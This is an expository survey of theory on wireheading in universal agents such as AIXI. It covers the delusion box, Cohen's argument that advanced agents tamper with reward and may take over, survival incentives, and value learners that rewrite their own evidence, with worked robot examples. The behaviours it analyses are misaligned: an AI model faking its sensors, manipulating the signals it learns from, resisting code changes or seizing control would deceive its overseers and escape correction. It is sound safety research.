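# Formal results on universal-prior value learners and corrupted reward channels

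## Reward signals, universal agents and wireheading

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from a numerical signal, called the reward. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. After each action, the environment sends back an observation that includes the reward. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time, and its designers choose the reward so that a high total should indicate good work.

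A sensor, a line of code, a person pressing keys or something else physical has to produce the number, though. The number can therefore be wrong, and an agent with enough control over its surroundings can corrupt it. Wireheading is an agent's own tampering with its reward or its sensory evidence to make things look favourable. The word recalls experiments like those of James Olds and Peter Milner, who reported in 1954 that rats would work for electrical stimulation of their own brains. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) argue that reinforcement learning does not suit generally intelligent agents because such an agent has an incentive to short-circuit its reward sensor. Since about 2011, a small group of theorists has tried to define agents that lack this incentive, and to work out what any agent can learn from a reward that may be false.

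### States, rewards and beliefs

The usual mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats as canonical. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function. The Markov assumption is that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

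A robot moves among three states, a kitchen, a hall and a cupboard, with the hall between the other two. At each step the robot either stays put or tries to move next door, and a move succeeds with probability 0.8. The designer wants the dishes washed, so every step that ends in the kitchen earns a reward of 0.6 and every other step earns nothing. If the robot is in the hall with two steps left, its best plan is to head for the kitchen. With probability 0.8 it arrives on the first step, stays there and collects 1.2 in total. With probability 0.2 it fails and tries again, for an expected reward of 0.48. The plan's expected reward is therefore 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.48 = 1.056.

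Now suppose the reward meter is in the cupboard, with a dial that the robot can hold at 1 for as long as it stands there. The true reward of a state is what the state is worth, which is 0 for the cupboard, and the observed reward is what the agent receives, which is 1 there. The same sum for the cupboard comes to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.76. A robot that maximises observed reward goes to the cupboard without making any error in its calculation.

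This robot knows its MDP. A more realistic agent does not know the probabilities, and often does not know which state it is in. It has only its starting assumptions and its interaction history, the sequence of its actions and observations so far. A Bayesian agent expresses its assumptions as a prior, which gives a probability to each environment it considers possible. After each observation, it multiplies each environment's probability by the probability of that observation in that environment, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. If the robot starts with even odds between a house where moves succeed four times in five and a house where they succeed one time in five, and its first move succeeds, its posterior is 0.8 for the first house and 0.2 for the second.

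### AIXI and the universal prior

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised, is this kind of agent taken to its limit. In the simplified form that Daniel Dewey used in 2011, when he proposed an alternative to it, the rule at step *k* is to choose the action *a* that maximises

Σ (r_k + r_{k+1} + … + r_m) × P(future | history, a)

The sum runs over every possible future up to a final step *m*. For each future, the agent multiplies the total reward it would receive by the probability of that future given the history and the action. It then takes the action with the highest sum. The future also depends on the agent's own later choices, which the short form leaves implicit. Ring and Orseau make this explicit in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), where the value of an action is an average over the observations that might follow it, and the value of a history is the payoff at that point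 plus the value of the best next action. This extends the robot's two-step calculation to all futures.

AIXI takes its probabilities from the universal prior. It treats each candidate environment as a computer program *q* that takes in actions and puts out observations, and gives that program the weight 2^(−|q|), where |q| is its length in bits. A program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. The probability of a history is the summed weight of all the programs that would have produced it. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes the universal prior as a belief that simple explanations are more likely to be right than complex ones. The designer doesn't have to list the possible worlds in advance, because every computable environment has some weight and enough evidence can make any of them the most probable.

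Nobody can run AIXI, because computing its sum would require knowing which of infinitely many programs eventually produce the observed history, and no algorithm can decide that in general. Ring and Orseau still defend working with such agents because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, which makes it a good guide to the limits of computable ones. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, add that a more intelligent agent has reason to come closer to the Bayesian ideal. They also warn against reading too much into Bayesian results when considering neural networks, which update on new data much less than perfectly. The warning applies to most of the theory of wireheading. A theorem about AIXI describes the consequences of maximising observed reward without mistakes, but doesn't establish whether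 a particular trained system does this.

### The delusion box

AIXI's rule does not specify what reward is for. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would therefore find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not learn what its users meant to teach it. Ring and Orseau later modeled this possibility.

Ring and Orseau split the environment in two. An inner environment produces observations as usual, and a "delusion box" applies a function to each one before it reaches the agent. The agent writes this function, so each action consists of an ordinary action in the world and a program for the box. At first, the box passes observations through unchanged. They assume that the agent has explored enough to be sufficiently confident that the box exists, and then ask which agents would use it.

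They compare four agents, all built on AIXI's plan of maximising expected utility under a prior. The agents differ in their utility function, which here assigns a number to an interaction history, and in how they weight the future.

The reinforcement-learning agent takes the reward in its latest observation as its utility, so it programs the box to always show 1, the maximum. Ring and Orseau calculate how sure the agent must be that the box exists before it does this. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Even if a world without the box gave no reward for trying to use it and the maximum reward for not trying, the agent would choose the box, at the latest, once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). For the kitchen robot, with r̄ = 0.6, that is about 0.71.

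The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 the first time its observations show that it has reached its goal, and this utility halves with each step of delay. If reaching the goal in the world takes ten steps and faking it with the box takes two, the agent uses the box as soon as P exceeds 2^(2−10), or about 0.4 per cent. A stricter definition of the goal would not help much, because the goal would still be a pattern in the observations and the box can produce any pattern.

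The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes errors in a complicated world but none when a box shows it the same symbol repeatedly, so it also uses the box.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box. Its utility rises as it rules out candidate environments, which lowers the total weight of the programs consistent with its history. The agent learns nothing about the inner environment from a box that runs the agent's own program. While it looks only at the box's output, every world that contains a box remains a candidate, so the total cannot fall below the combined weight of those worlds. The true world has only part of that weight, so the agent can lower the total further, but only by observing the inner environment.

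The result for the knowledge-seeking agent is weaker than the contrast suggests. Ring and Orseau offer "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems. They state that a version of the agent that already knows its environment will not use the delusion box *consistently*, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best candidate for artificial general intelligence. This seems a strange recommendation. The agent is immune because it has no interest in any outcome except being surprised, and an employer would normally want something else. Bill Hibbard's reply, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, defines utility on the agent's learned model of the world, so that a faked observation would gain the agent nothing. This requires an accurate model, a condition Hibbard accepts, arguing that an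 agent with a bad model will fail in simpler ways first.

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent can in effect die. In a simplified case, where the only alternative to its own program is a "simpleton" that sets the box to zero, the reinforcement-learning agent's best behaviour becomes identical to that of an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code intact. The box already provides its reward, so it only has to remain able to use it. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations to gain utility from the box, which leaves them unable to see danger. The reinforcement-learning agent only has to overwrite its reward, a single number, and can still observe the rest of the world.

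### From tampering to taking control

Ring and Orseau assume a delusion box and ask which agents would use it. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), assume no such device and argue that ordinary learning would lead a sufficiently capable agent to tamper with its reward. Cohen and Hutter, with Badri Vellambi, had already sketched the outcome in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), where an agent that managed to take over the world could then secure maximal reward for itself. The 2022 paper adds the steps that lead there and relies on six assumptions. Cohen later went through them in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, and in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

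The thought experiment assumes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the display, software converts the image to a number, and the agent receives that number as reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both a distal hypothesis, that reward is the number on the box, and a proximal hypothesis, that reward is the number that reaches the camera. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, the two hypotheses predict the same rewards, so no amount of ordinary training data can distinguish them.

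Cohen first assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does, so it will think of both the proximal and the distal hypothesis. He also assumes that it plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information, that it has no overwhelming prior bias towards the distal hypothesis, and that testing the two takes little effort. The agent can put a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera and see which number arrives as reward, and the result will support the proximal hypothesis over the distal one.

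To see how these conditions work together, suppose the kitchen robot does not know whether its reward depends on the dishes or the dial, and nobody has touched the dial so far. Let the program for "reward depends on the dial" be three bits longer than the program for "reward depends on the dishes", so that the universal prior gives odds of eight to one for the dishes. Washing up earns 0.6 a step under either hypothesis. A trip to try the dial takes three steps, which earn nothing, and if the dial does control the reward, the robot can collect 1 a step from then on. The trip is worth making if the robot has at least 44 steps ahead of it. If the dial program is thirty bits longer, the minimum rises to nearly five billion steps.

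Cohen himself names several ways the argument could fail. An agent that has only played chess would probably find "reward comes from winning" so much simpler than any explanation involving computers and memory cells that it would not test the difference. A myopic agent, one that cares only about its next few rewards, would not find the experiment worth the reward it gave up. Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent that breaks the assumption about rational exploration. He doubts that developers will arrive at such designs by accident. In the essay he gives estimates that he calls optimistically biased: a 40 per cent chance that the planning assumption fails for at least 40 per cent of very advanced agents that careless developers run, and 25 to 30 per cent for comparable failures of the assumptions about bias and about tests giving up little reward. These are his personal estimates and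 are not based on measurement.

Training does not easily solve this problem either. One of the interviewers suggested showing the agent some faked readings and telling it that they do not count. Cohen replied that someone would have to press a button to mark them as false, and the proximal hypothesis would then become "reward is what the camera sees *unless the button is down*". A simplicity prior gives this longer hypothesis somewhat less weight. Cohen thinks it is worth investigating whether adding enough such exceptions could make its weight negligible.

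The step from tampering to catastrophe depends on two assumptions. The first is that an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably achieve something if we cannot conceive of a theoretical argument ruling it out. The second is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at a game that it is possible to win. An agent that already controls its reward still has a reason to compete with people, because somebody may take that control away. With a long horizon, even cutting the risk of interruption from one in a million to one in ten million raises expected reward, and Cohen's agent would spend energy on it that people need for growing food. This is the survival behaviour of Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent on a larger scale. The first of these assumptions seems the weakest of the six, since it treats our inability to prove something impossible as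 evidence that it can happen. The argument's earlier steps do not depend on it. An agent could learn that its reward follows the camera and act on that in ways that stop far short of taking over the world.

The main objection is to the starting assumption that trained agents optimise reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that in general they do not. Training uses reward to strengthen some behaviours over others, and the resulting agent need not represent reward or aim at it, just as selectively bred animals need not aim at the breeder's approval. Cohen replies with a case where he thinks there is no real difference between being trained by reward and aiming at it. An agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty tries at each. To do well, it has to work out during the first few tries what makes the score go up, and then do that. Cohen says that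 an agent that treats the score as evidence of what it should do is trying to maximise reward under another name, and that having found this strategy useful in games, it would have reason to consider it elsewhere.

The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of agent. A note that Turner added in 2023 limits his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly and do not plan with an explicit model of the world. AIXI plans by definition, and so does the agent in Cohen's argument. The boundary between the two kinds is disputed. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question asking for proofs or experiments, cites the essayist gwern as holding, against Turner, that a broad range of algorithms do optimise reward. Turner's objection has little force against an agent that explicitly computes expected reward and picks the maximum. It has more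 force for a large neural network shaped by reinforcement learning, and there Cohen's 2022 argument relies on an assumption about what competence requires.

### Incentive and recognition

Tampering raises the questions of whether the agent would gain, by its own standard, from corrupting its evidence, and whether an agent with nothing to gain could tell corrupted evidence from sound evidence.

The answers can differ. In Ring and Orseau's simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent still receives information about the true reward through the unaltered part of its observations. It could tell from this that the number from the box is false, but it keeps using the box because it maximises that number. A robot that cares only about clean dishes would never touch the dial. But if its meter was already faulty when the robot was first switched on, it has no accurate readings to compare with,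 and its goal does not help it identify which rooms the meter misreports.

To address the incentive to wirehead, Dewey proposed scoring the whole interaction history with a utility function instead of adding up rewards. The corrupt-reward MDP formalizes the problem of recognizing corrupted rewards. In this model, a corruption function maps each state's true reward to the reward the agent observes, which makes it possible to prove what the agent can and cannot learn.

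## Observation-utility maximisers: scoring the whole history

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argues that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal will often set a very capable agent against the people it works for. His first replacement is the observation-utility maximiser, which keeps AIXI's plan and AIXI's probabilities and changes what the agent adds up. The designer writes a fixed function U that gives a single number to a complete interaction history, from the first action to the last observation. At step *k*, each agent picks the action *a* with the highest sum:

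| Agent | Sum over all possible futures |
|---|---|
| AIXI | Σ (r_k + … + r_m) × P(future \| history, a) |
| Observation-utility maximiser | Σ U(history, a, future) × P(future \| history, a) |

AIXI scores each possible future by the rewards it predicts the environment will send, which are among its observations. An observation-utility maximiser instead applies its current utility function, U, to the whole predicted history. U may count the reward signal, ignore it, or treat it as one piece of evidence among others.

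The kitchen robot from the earlier example is in the hall with two steps left, choosing between the kitchen and the cupboard with the dial. U gives 0.6 for each step on which the robot's camera shows the kitchen and 0 for every other step, whatever the meter reads.

| Plan | Rooms the camera shows | Probability | Sum of rewards | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | kitchen, kitchen | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
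| Kitchen | hall, kitchen | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Kitchen | hall, hall | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Cupboard | cupboard, cupboard | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Cupboard | hall, cupboard | 0.16 | 1 | 0 |
| Cupboard | hall, hall | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The reinforcement learner goes to the cupboard, as before. The observation-utility maximiser scores the kitchen 1.056 and the cupboard 0, so it goes to the kitchen. Both robots predict the same meter readings, but the second does not use them to choose where to go.

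### Rewriting U, memory and sensors

Dewey thinks such an agent would not cheat by rewriting its utility function, because it scores every future with its current function, including futures in which it has a different one. Suppose the robot could spend a step replacing U with a function that gives full marks to any history. That would leave one step to reach the kitchen, which is worth at most 0.48 under the current U, and the edited robot would have no reason to go there. The edit therefore scores lower than the plan worth 1.056.

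This argument depends on the agent foreseeing how the edit would change its later choices. Anja Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* compares several ways an agent can treat a change in its own utility function. An agent that judges everything by the function it will hold at the end always accepts what Orseau and Ring call the Simpleton Gambit, an offer of maximal utility in return for becoming a program that repeats one default action forever. An agent that judges by its present function, and assumes it will always keep that function, plans for opportunities that it predictably won't take.

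A reader of her post illustrated this with a game of two moves. Sending A twice is worth 10 to the agent, A then B is worth −1, B then A is worth 0, and B twice is worth 1. Between the moves, a program will swap the values of the two sequences that begin with A. An agent that ignores the swap sends A, and its altered self then sends B, which gives a result worth −1 by the original values. An agent that foresees the swap sends B first, because its altered self will send B again, and gets 1. The discussion produced a version of the agent that does this by treating its later selves as other players and predicting their moves. Heinisch liked it but said it was no longer really AIXI. Dewey's argument is convincing for an agent with this foresight, but his decision rule doesn't supply it, since the rule assumes that the agent will maximise the same U at every later step.

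Heinisch also cites a 2012 result by Bill Hibbard, who showed that an agent able to change its own policy will not do so if it starts with the optimal policy and changes only for a strict improvement.

Dewey applies the same reasoning to memory. The robot could stand in the cupboard and write "kitchen, kitchen" into its log, but the history it predicts before doing so still contains the cupboard, and U scores that history. The false log would only lead the robot to make worse choices later. This argument holds as long as U applies to the actual sequence of actions and observations. If an engineer built the robot to compute U from its log instead, the false entry would raise its utility.

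Dewey's argument about sensors requires more of the designer, because it relies on a properly designed U that accounts for how reliable the sensors are. An agent that tampers with its sensors leaves evidence in its interaction history, so U gives little weight to the observations that follow, and the tampering doesn't lead to a high score.

### What U would have to recognise

Suppose the robot can use its first step to stick a photograph of the kitchen over its camera, and that this always works. Both remaining observations then show the kitchen, and together they are worth 1.2 under the U in the table. Walking to the kitchen is worth 1.056, so the robot chooses the photograph. The robot gains more from faking when the real task is harder. If its wheels slip so that a move succeeds only one time in five, walking is worth 0.336, while the photograph is still worth 1.2.

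The robot correctly predicts that it will be standing in the hall behind a photograph, but U has no term for the robot's location. Like Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent, the robot recognises that the evidence is corrupted and still prefers it.

The designer can amend U so that it gives no utility after the action "stick photograph on camera", but the robot may then point the camera at a poster of a kitchen. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, notes that a utility function over histories can punish actions that look like wireheading, because histories include the agent's actions, but that the agent would exploit any flaw in the instructions. The penalty would therefore have to be perfect. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes the same problem for a system that learns to build bridges from examples. It can play a video of bridge-building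 to its own camera. The trainers can add a negative example with a television in front of the lens, but they cannot anticipate every such trick, particularly if the rest of the system keeps learning while the part that judges success stays fixed.

Dewey's claim about sensors is therefore true of a U that recognises every trace of tampering, but the designer still has to write that U. This looks like a serious gap, since the agent knows U exactly and can search it for omissions the designer missed. Tampering that leaves no trace in the history is an even worse problem, because U must give identical histories the same score.

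### Scoring the model instead of the observations

Hibbard's model-based utility functions, which he also published in 2012, score the agent's learned model of the world, so they don't need the list of forbidden tricks. His paper presents examples of agents with such functions that do not choose to delude themselves. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* he also uses himself as an example. He doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he can predict from his model of the world that the drug would stop him valuing his health and the people close to him, and he values them now.

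For the robot, this means scoring each step as 0.6 times its model's probability that it is really in the kitchen. Under a good model, the robot is still in the hall after the photograph goes up, so the photograph scores nothing. But if a bad model gave more than an 88 per cent chance that covering the camera moves the robot to the kitchen, the photograph would again score higher than the walk.

Hibbard's agent is still an observation-utility maximiser, because the model it computes from its history is a function of that history. Hibbard contributes a way of writing U that spares the designer from listing the ways of faking a kitchen. The designer must instead put a description of a kitchen in U before knowing what form the agent's model will take. The agent has to match that description against the structures it learns, and if nothing matches, or the wrong thing does, the score means little.

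Mennen's proposal goes further by defining utility on the program the world runs on and the agent's actions, which together determine everything that happens, and leaving observations out. At each step, the agent weighs the programs that fit its history as AIXI does, and multiplies each weight by the utility of its own actions in that program. Mennen says that this formulation carries no danger of wireheading. Covering the camera with a photograph doesn't wash the dishes in the program, so it doesn't earn the utility of washing them. But evaluating U now requires working out everything that happens in an arbitrary program and how desirable it is, and a program under the universal prior has no label marking which of its variables are dishes.

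Demski argues that examples labelled by people also fail to teach the system which states of its model count. "Building a bridge" fits the labels, but so does "a situation that people labelled as bridge-building in this training set", and the second description can never fit the labels worse than the first. No negative example separates them, since nobody can label one situation both ways. The two descriptions are related in the same way as Cohen's distal and proximal hypotheses about reward. Demski tentatively suggests having people judge made-up cases as well, including worlds in which no one is labelling anything. The system would then have to explain its model in terms that people can follow, which is also an unsolved problem.

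### A definition that fits every agent

Dewey pointed out a further difficulty in a draft of his paper. For any agent A, let U be 1 for a history in which every action is the one A would have taken, and 0 for every other history. The agent that maximises this U behaves exactly like A, so every agent is an observation-utility maximiser under some U. Dewey admitted that he could not show a characteristic pattern of behaviour for the class, as he had for reward maximisers. More generally, according to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, any history of behaviour is consistent with having a utility function, because the function could rate that history above all others.

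Critics in online discussions of the draft objected that the construction is a cheat, because the maximiser has to work out what A would do, label that action with a 1 and then choose it, so the maximising contributes nothing to the choice. This describes the mechanism fairly, but the definition still admits the construction because it mentions only the scores and the choice.

Heinisch gives a less artificial case. The sum of rewards is a function of the interaction history, so AIXI is the observation-utility maximiser whose U adds up rewards. Such an agent has no incentive to rewrite U or forge its memories, but it goes straight to the cupboard. Dewey's arguments about rewriting U and falsifying memory rest on the agent judging futures by its present function, and they hold for a wide range of functions. Whether the agent leaves its sensors alone depends entirely on the function. The claim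 that observation-utility maximisers do not wirehead is therefore false of the class as a whole, though it may be true of particular members. The claim would regain some content if the theory admitted only functions that are short, say, or that score states of the world, but then the restriction would support the claim, rather than the fact that the agent is an observation-utility maximiser.

An observation-utility maximiser differs from a reinforcement learner whose final reward is defined as U of the history, because the reinforcement learner receives its reward from the environment. If a box on the wall computes U and sends the result to an AIXI agent as reward, the agent maximises whatever the box will send and has a reason to capture the box. An observation-utility maximiser that evaluates U itself gains nothing by changing what the box sends, unless U counts it. The drawback, according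 to Heinisch, is that the designer must know the whole utility function ahead of time. She calls this a strictly harder problem than specifying rewards and, for the same reason, a strictly safer approach.

### Which functions have a best policy

For some choices of U, expected utility is undefined, so the agent has nothing to maximise. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, considers agents whose hypotheses include all computable functions. He shows that the expected utility of any policy is undefined if utility has no upper or lower limit, under some assumptions, one of which he calls perhaps not so plausible. A short program can describe an enormous payoff, so utility can grow faster along the list of programs than their weights shrink. Heinisch notes that the problem doesn't arise when the agent looks only a fixed number of steps ahead and has finitely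 many possible observations, since there are then only finitely many histories to average over.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define a version of AIXI with an unlimited lifetime for a general class of utility functions. They believe they are the first to do so rigorously. They are motivated partly by safety, citing Cohen's argument that AIXI would seek power whatever rewards its creators gave it, and they want a theory in which the user can specify the goal. The class still includes the ordinary discounted reward sum, so any safety benefit depends on which utility function the user chooses.

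Wyeth and Hutter's main condition is continuity, which means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired accuracy. In their example of what goes wrong without it, an agent may press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* gives a utility of 1 − 1/*t*, with no discounting. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and at step 100 gives 0.99, so it is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. Mennen considered nearly the same example in 2012 and imposed a similar condition. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy exists under continuity.

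### Histories that stop

The universal prior creates another problem because it includes programs that produce, for example, ten observations and then run forever without producing an eleventh. No algorithm can identify and exclude all such programs, so AIXI's mixture includes them. The probabilities of the possible next observations can then add up to less than the probability of the history so far. A distribution with this defect is called a semimeasure, and the missing probability is called the semimeasure loss.

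Semimeasure loss is easy to overlook with a reward sum, because a history that stops earns no further reward. The loss is usually treated as the probability that the agent dies. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter showed in 2016 that, for reward maximisers, this is equivalent to moving permanently to a state with zero reward. An agent whose rewards are all negative will then seek death, because zero reward is better than, say, −1 a step. A general U scores complete histories, so the designer must also assign a utility to every history that ends early.

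Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the loss as ignorance, so that when a program stops predicting, the missing probability could belong to any continuation. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of sharing out the missing probability. It scores each policy by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score. This score is called a Choquet integral.

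In a small example called the "perilous" environment, the agent chooses action 1 or action 2 at each step and receives a reward equal to the action's number. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Action 1 is safe, but whenever the agent takes action 2, there is an even chance that the interaction stops before the reward arrives.

Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, since the first reward contributes 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2, the second 2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/8, and so on, so action 1 is better if stopping is death.

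If the agent treats stopping as ignorance about what follows, it assumes the worst case, a reward of 1 at every remaining step, since this environment has no lower reward. Half the probability is lost at the first step, when the remaining rewards would be worth at least 1, adding 1/2. A quarter is lost at the second step, when they would be worth at least 1/2, adding 1/8. These additions also sum to 2/3, so always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3 and beats action 1. Wyeth and Hutter remark only that the Choquet value is higher than the death value in this case, but the difference is large enough to reverse the agent's choice. A third method, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, ignores programs once they stop predicting and rescales the rest, making action 2 worth 2.

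The death and ignorance readings agree when rewards are never negative and 0 is one of the possible rewards. The worst continuation then gives zero reward, as death does, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that in this case the Choquet integral equals AIXI's standard value. For other utility functions the choice matters. Suppose U is 1 if the robot breaks no dish in its first hundred steps and 0 otherwise, and a history stops at step ten with every dish intact. A designer who treats this as death might well score it 1, and the robot could then improve its chance of scoring 1 by having itself switched off. Under the ignorance reading the history scores 0, because the worst continuation includes a broken dish.

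The Choquet reading also has the technical advantage that if an algorithm can approximate U from below, an algorithm can do the same for the expected utility of the best policy. With the death reading this can fail, for example when some rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss matches a chance of death, and they concede that ignorance alone does not justify expecting the worst. They call their analysis exploratory, and Wyeth's post *AIXI with general utility functions* describes the paper as an early conference paper without complete proofs.

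## Learning which utility function is the right one

An observation-utility maximiser needs its whole utility function before it acts, and it cannot correct a mistake in that function later. Dewey's second proposal, the value learner, starts with many candidate utility functions, each of which scores a complete history, and learns from experience which of them is right. At each step it chooses the action *a* that maximises

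Σ P₁(future | history, a) × [ Σ U(history, a, future) × P₂(U | history, a, future) ]

The outer sum runs over possible futures and the inner sum over candidate utility functions. P₁ predicts what will happen, as AIXI's distribution does. P₂ gives the probability that each utility function is the right one, given a complete history. The agent scores each future with every candidate, weights each score by the probability that the candidate is right given that future, and adds up the results.

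Suppose the kitchen robot's owner wants either the dishes washed or the silver polished, and the robot gives each a probability of 1/2. Washing the dishes scores 1 under the dishes function and 0 under the silver function. Polish is scarce, so polishing scores only 0.2 under the silver function, and 0 under the dishes function. The owner has typed which task they want on a screen in the hall. If the robot starts washing without reading the screen, its expected utility is 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. If it reads the screen and does the task shown, its expected utility is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.6, so it reads the screen.

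P₂ has to condition on the future as well as the past, or the agent would see no value in learning. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post on Dewey's rule, gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to someone who may be at home or at work. The drone can find out where the person is for a small penalty. If it scores every future by its current beliefs, the two destinations score the same even after it finds out, so it has no reason to accept the penalty. It sees the benefit only if it scores each future by the beliefs it would hold in that future.

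A designer can easily weight the candidate utility functions wrongly, as Armstrong (2015) shows in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* with a dilemma borrowed from the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and gives equal probability to a utility function that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. Before acting, it can ask which is right and get a definitive answer. Suppose the designer weights both functions by 1/2 throughout, their probability before the agent asks. One cake after the answer "cake" then counts for 0.5 and three deaths after the answer "death" count for 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. If the designer instead uses the probabilities the agent will have after each answer, asking is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the agent asks. Armstrong says that Dewey's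 paper mixes the two approaches.

### What the designer has to supply

P₁ can be the universal prior, as in AIXI. For P₂, the designer needs a pool of candidate utility functions, a starting probability for each, and a rule for how strongly any history counts for or against each. A universal prior over utility functions would supply the pool and the starting probabilities.

A prior over utility functions does not determine what counts as evidence for them. Bayes' rule changes the probability of a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes an observation more or less likely than its rivals do. A program that predicts the word "dishes" on a robot's screen can be checked against what appears there, but a utility function that assigns 1 to clean dishes predicts nothing about the screen. The designer has to add the assumptions that owners usually type what they want and that the right utility function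 scores what the owner wants. Without such assumptions, each observation is equally likely under every utility function, and the robot's probabilities for those functions never change.

The prior's preference for short programs is also a poor guide to what the owner wants. The program for "a high reading on the meter" may well be shorter than the one for "clean dishes", and examples from a kitchen with an accurate meter fit both. The designer must choose a scale for each utility function too, because U and 100 × U rank every plan in the same order, but 100 × U counts a hundred times as much in the average.

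Once the designer has fixed P₂, the inner sum gives one number for each complete history, so it is a utility function. *Value learners & wireheading* makes this point about Dewey's equations. A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximiser with U written as a weighted average. Like other such maximisers, it has a reason not to change its scoring rule, but whether it leaves its evidence alone depends on P₂.

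The post also finds that approximating the rule tends to weaken its good properties. For example, an agent that looks only N steps ahead has a reason to make itself look only N − 1 steps ahead at the next step, so that it keeps planning toward the same end point.

### Dewey's footnote

Dewey considered whether a value learner might steer its own learning. He claims in a footnote that an agent that obeys the axioms of probability cannot purposely shift the probability of any utility function. For any plan π, the axioms do give

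Σ P(history | π) × P(U | history, π) = P(U | π)

where the sum runs over complete histories. On average, the agent's later belief in U equals the belief it has now. If it expected the evidence to favour U, it should already have raised the probability of U.

But this equation holds for one plan at a time, and an agent can steer its learning by choosing between plans. The axioms allow P(U | π) to differ between plans, and the footnote is true only if it is the same for every plan.

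A designer can guarantee this by deriving P₁ and P₂ from one joint distribution over environments and utility functions, in which the right function does not depend on what the agent does. Give each pair of an environment *q* and a function U a weight w(q, U), fixed before the agent acts. P₁ averages the predictions of the environments using these weights, and Bayes' rule gives

P₂(U | history) = Σ_q w(q, U) × q(history) ÷ Σ_q Σ_V w(q, V) × q(history)

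Here q(history) is the probability of the history's observations in environment *q*, given the history's actions, and V ranges over all the candidate functions. The agent's probability of choosing those actions would multiply the numerator and denominator equally, so it cancels. The expected later probability of U under a plan is the sum, over all histories, of P₂ times the history's probability under that plan. The denominator cancels, leaving Σ_q w(q, U), which is U's initial probability and does not depend on the plan.

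However, Dewey's rule takes P₁ and P₂ as separate inputs, so a designer could easily use a universal prior for P₁ and a handwritten rule of evidence for P₂. Suppose the handwritten rule gives probability 1 to whichever utility function the screen displays, and the robot can type on the screen.

| Plan | Value with P₁ and P₂ chosen separately | Value with one joint distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Wash the dishes without looking | 0.5 | 0.5 |
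| Read the screen and follow it | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Replace the message with "dishes", then wash them | 1 | 0.5 |

With separate distributions, the robot types "dishes" on the screen itself. P₁ correctly predicts that the screen will then display "dishes", and P₂ makes the dishes function certain given that display. This violates no axiom of probability, because P₁ and P₂ multiply to give a proper probability distribution for each plan. The dishes function is certain if the robot plans to type and 50% likely if it plans to read, so the designer has in effect specified that the robot's typing determines what the owner wants.

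With a joint distribution, the robot gains nothing by typing, because the word "dishes" is then equally likely to appear whatever the owner wants. The probability that the owner wants the dishes washed stays at 1/2, so washing is worth 0.5, which is less than the robot gets by reading. To get this result, the designer has to model how messages come to be on the screen, including how the robot might have put them there. The same model also lets the robot recognise corrupted evidence.

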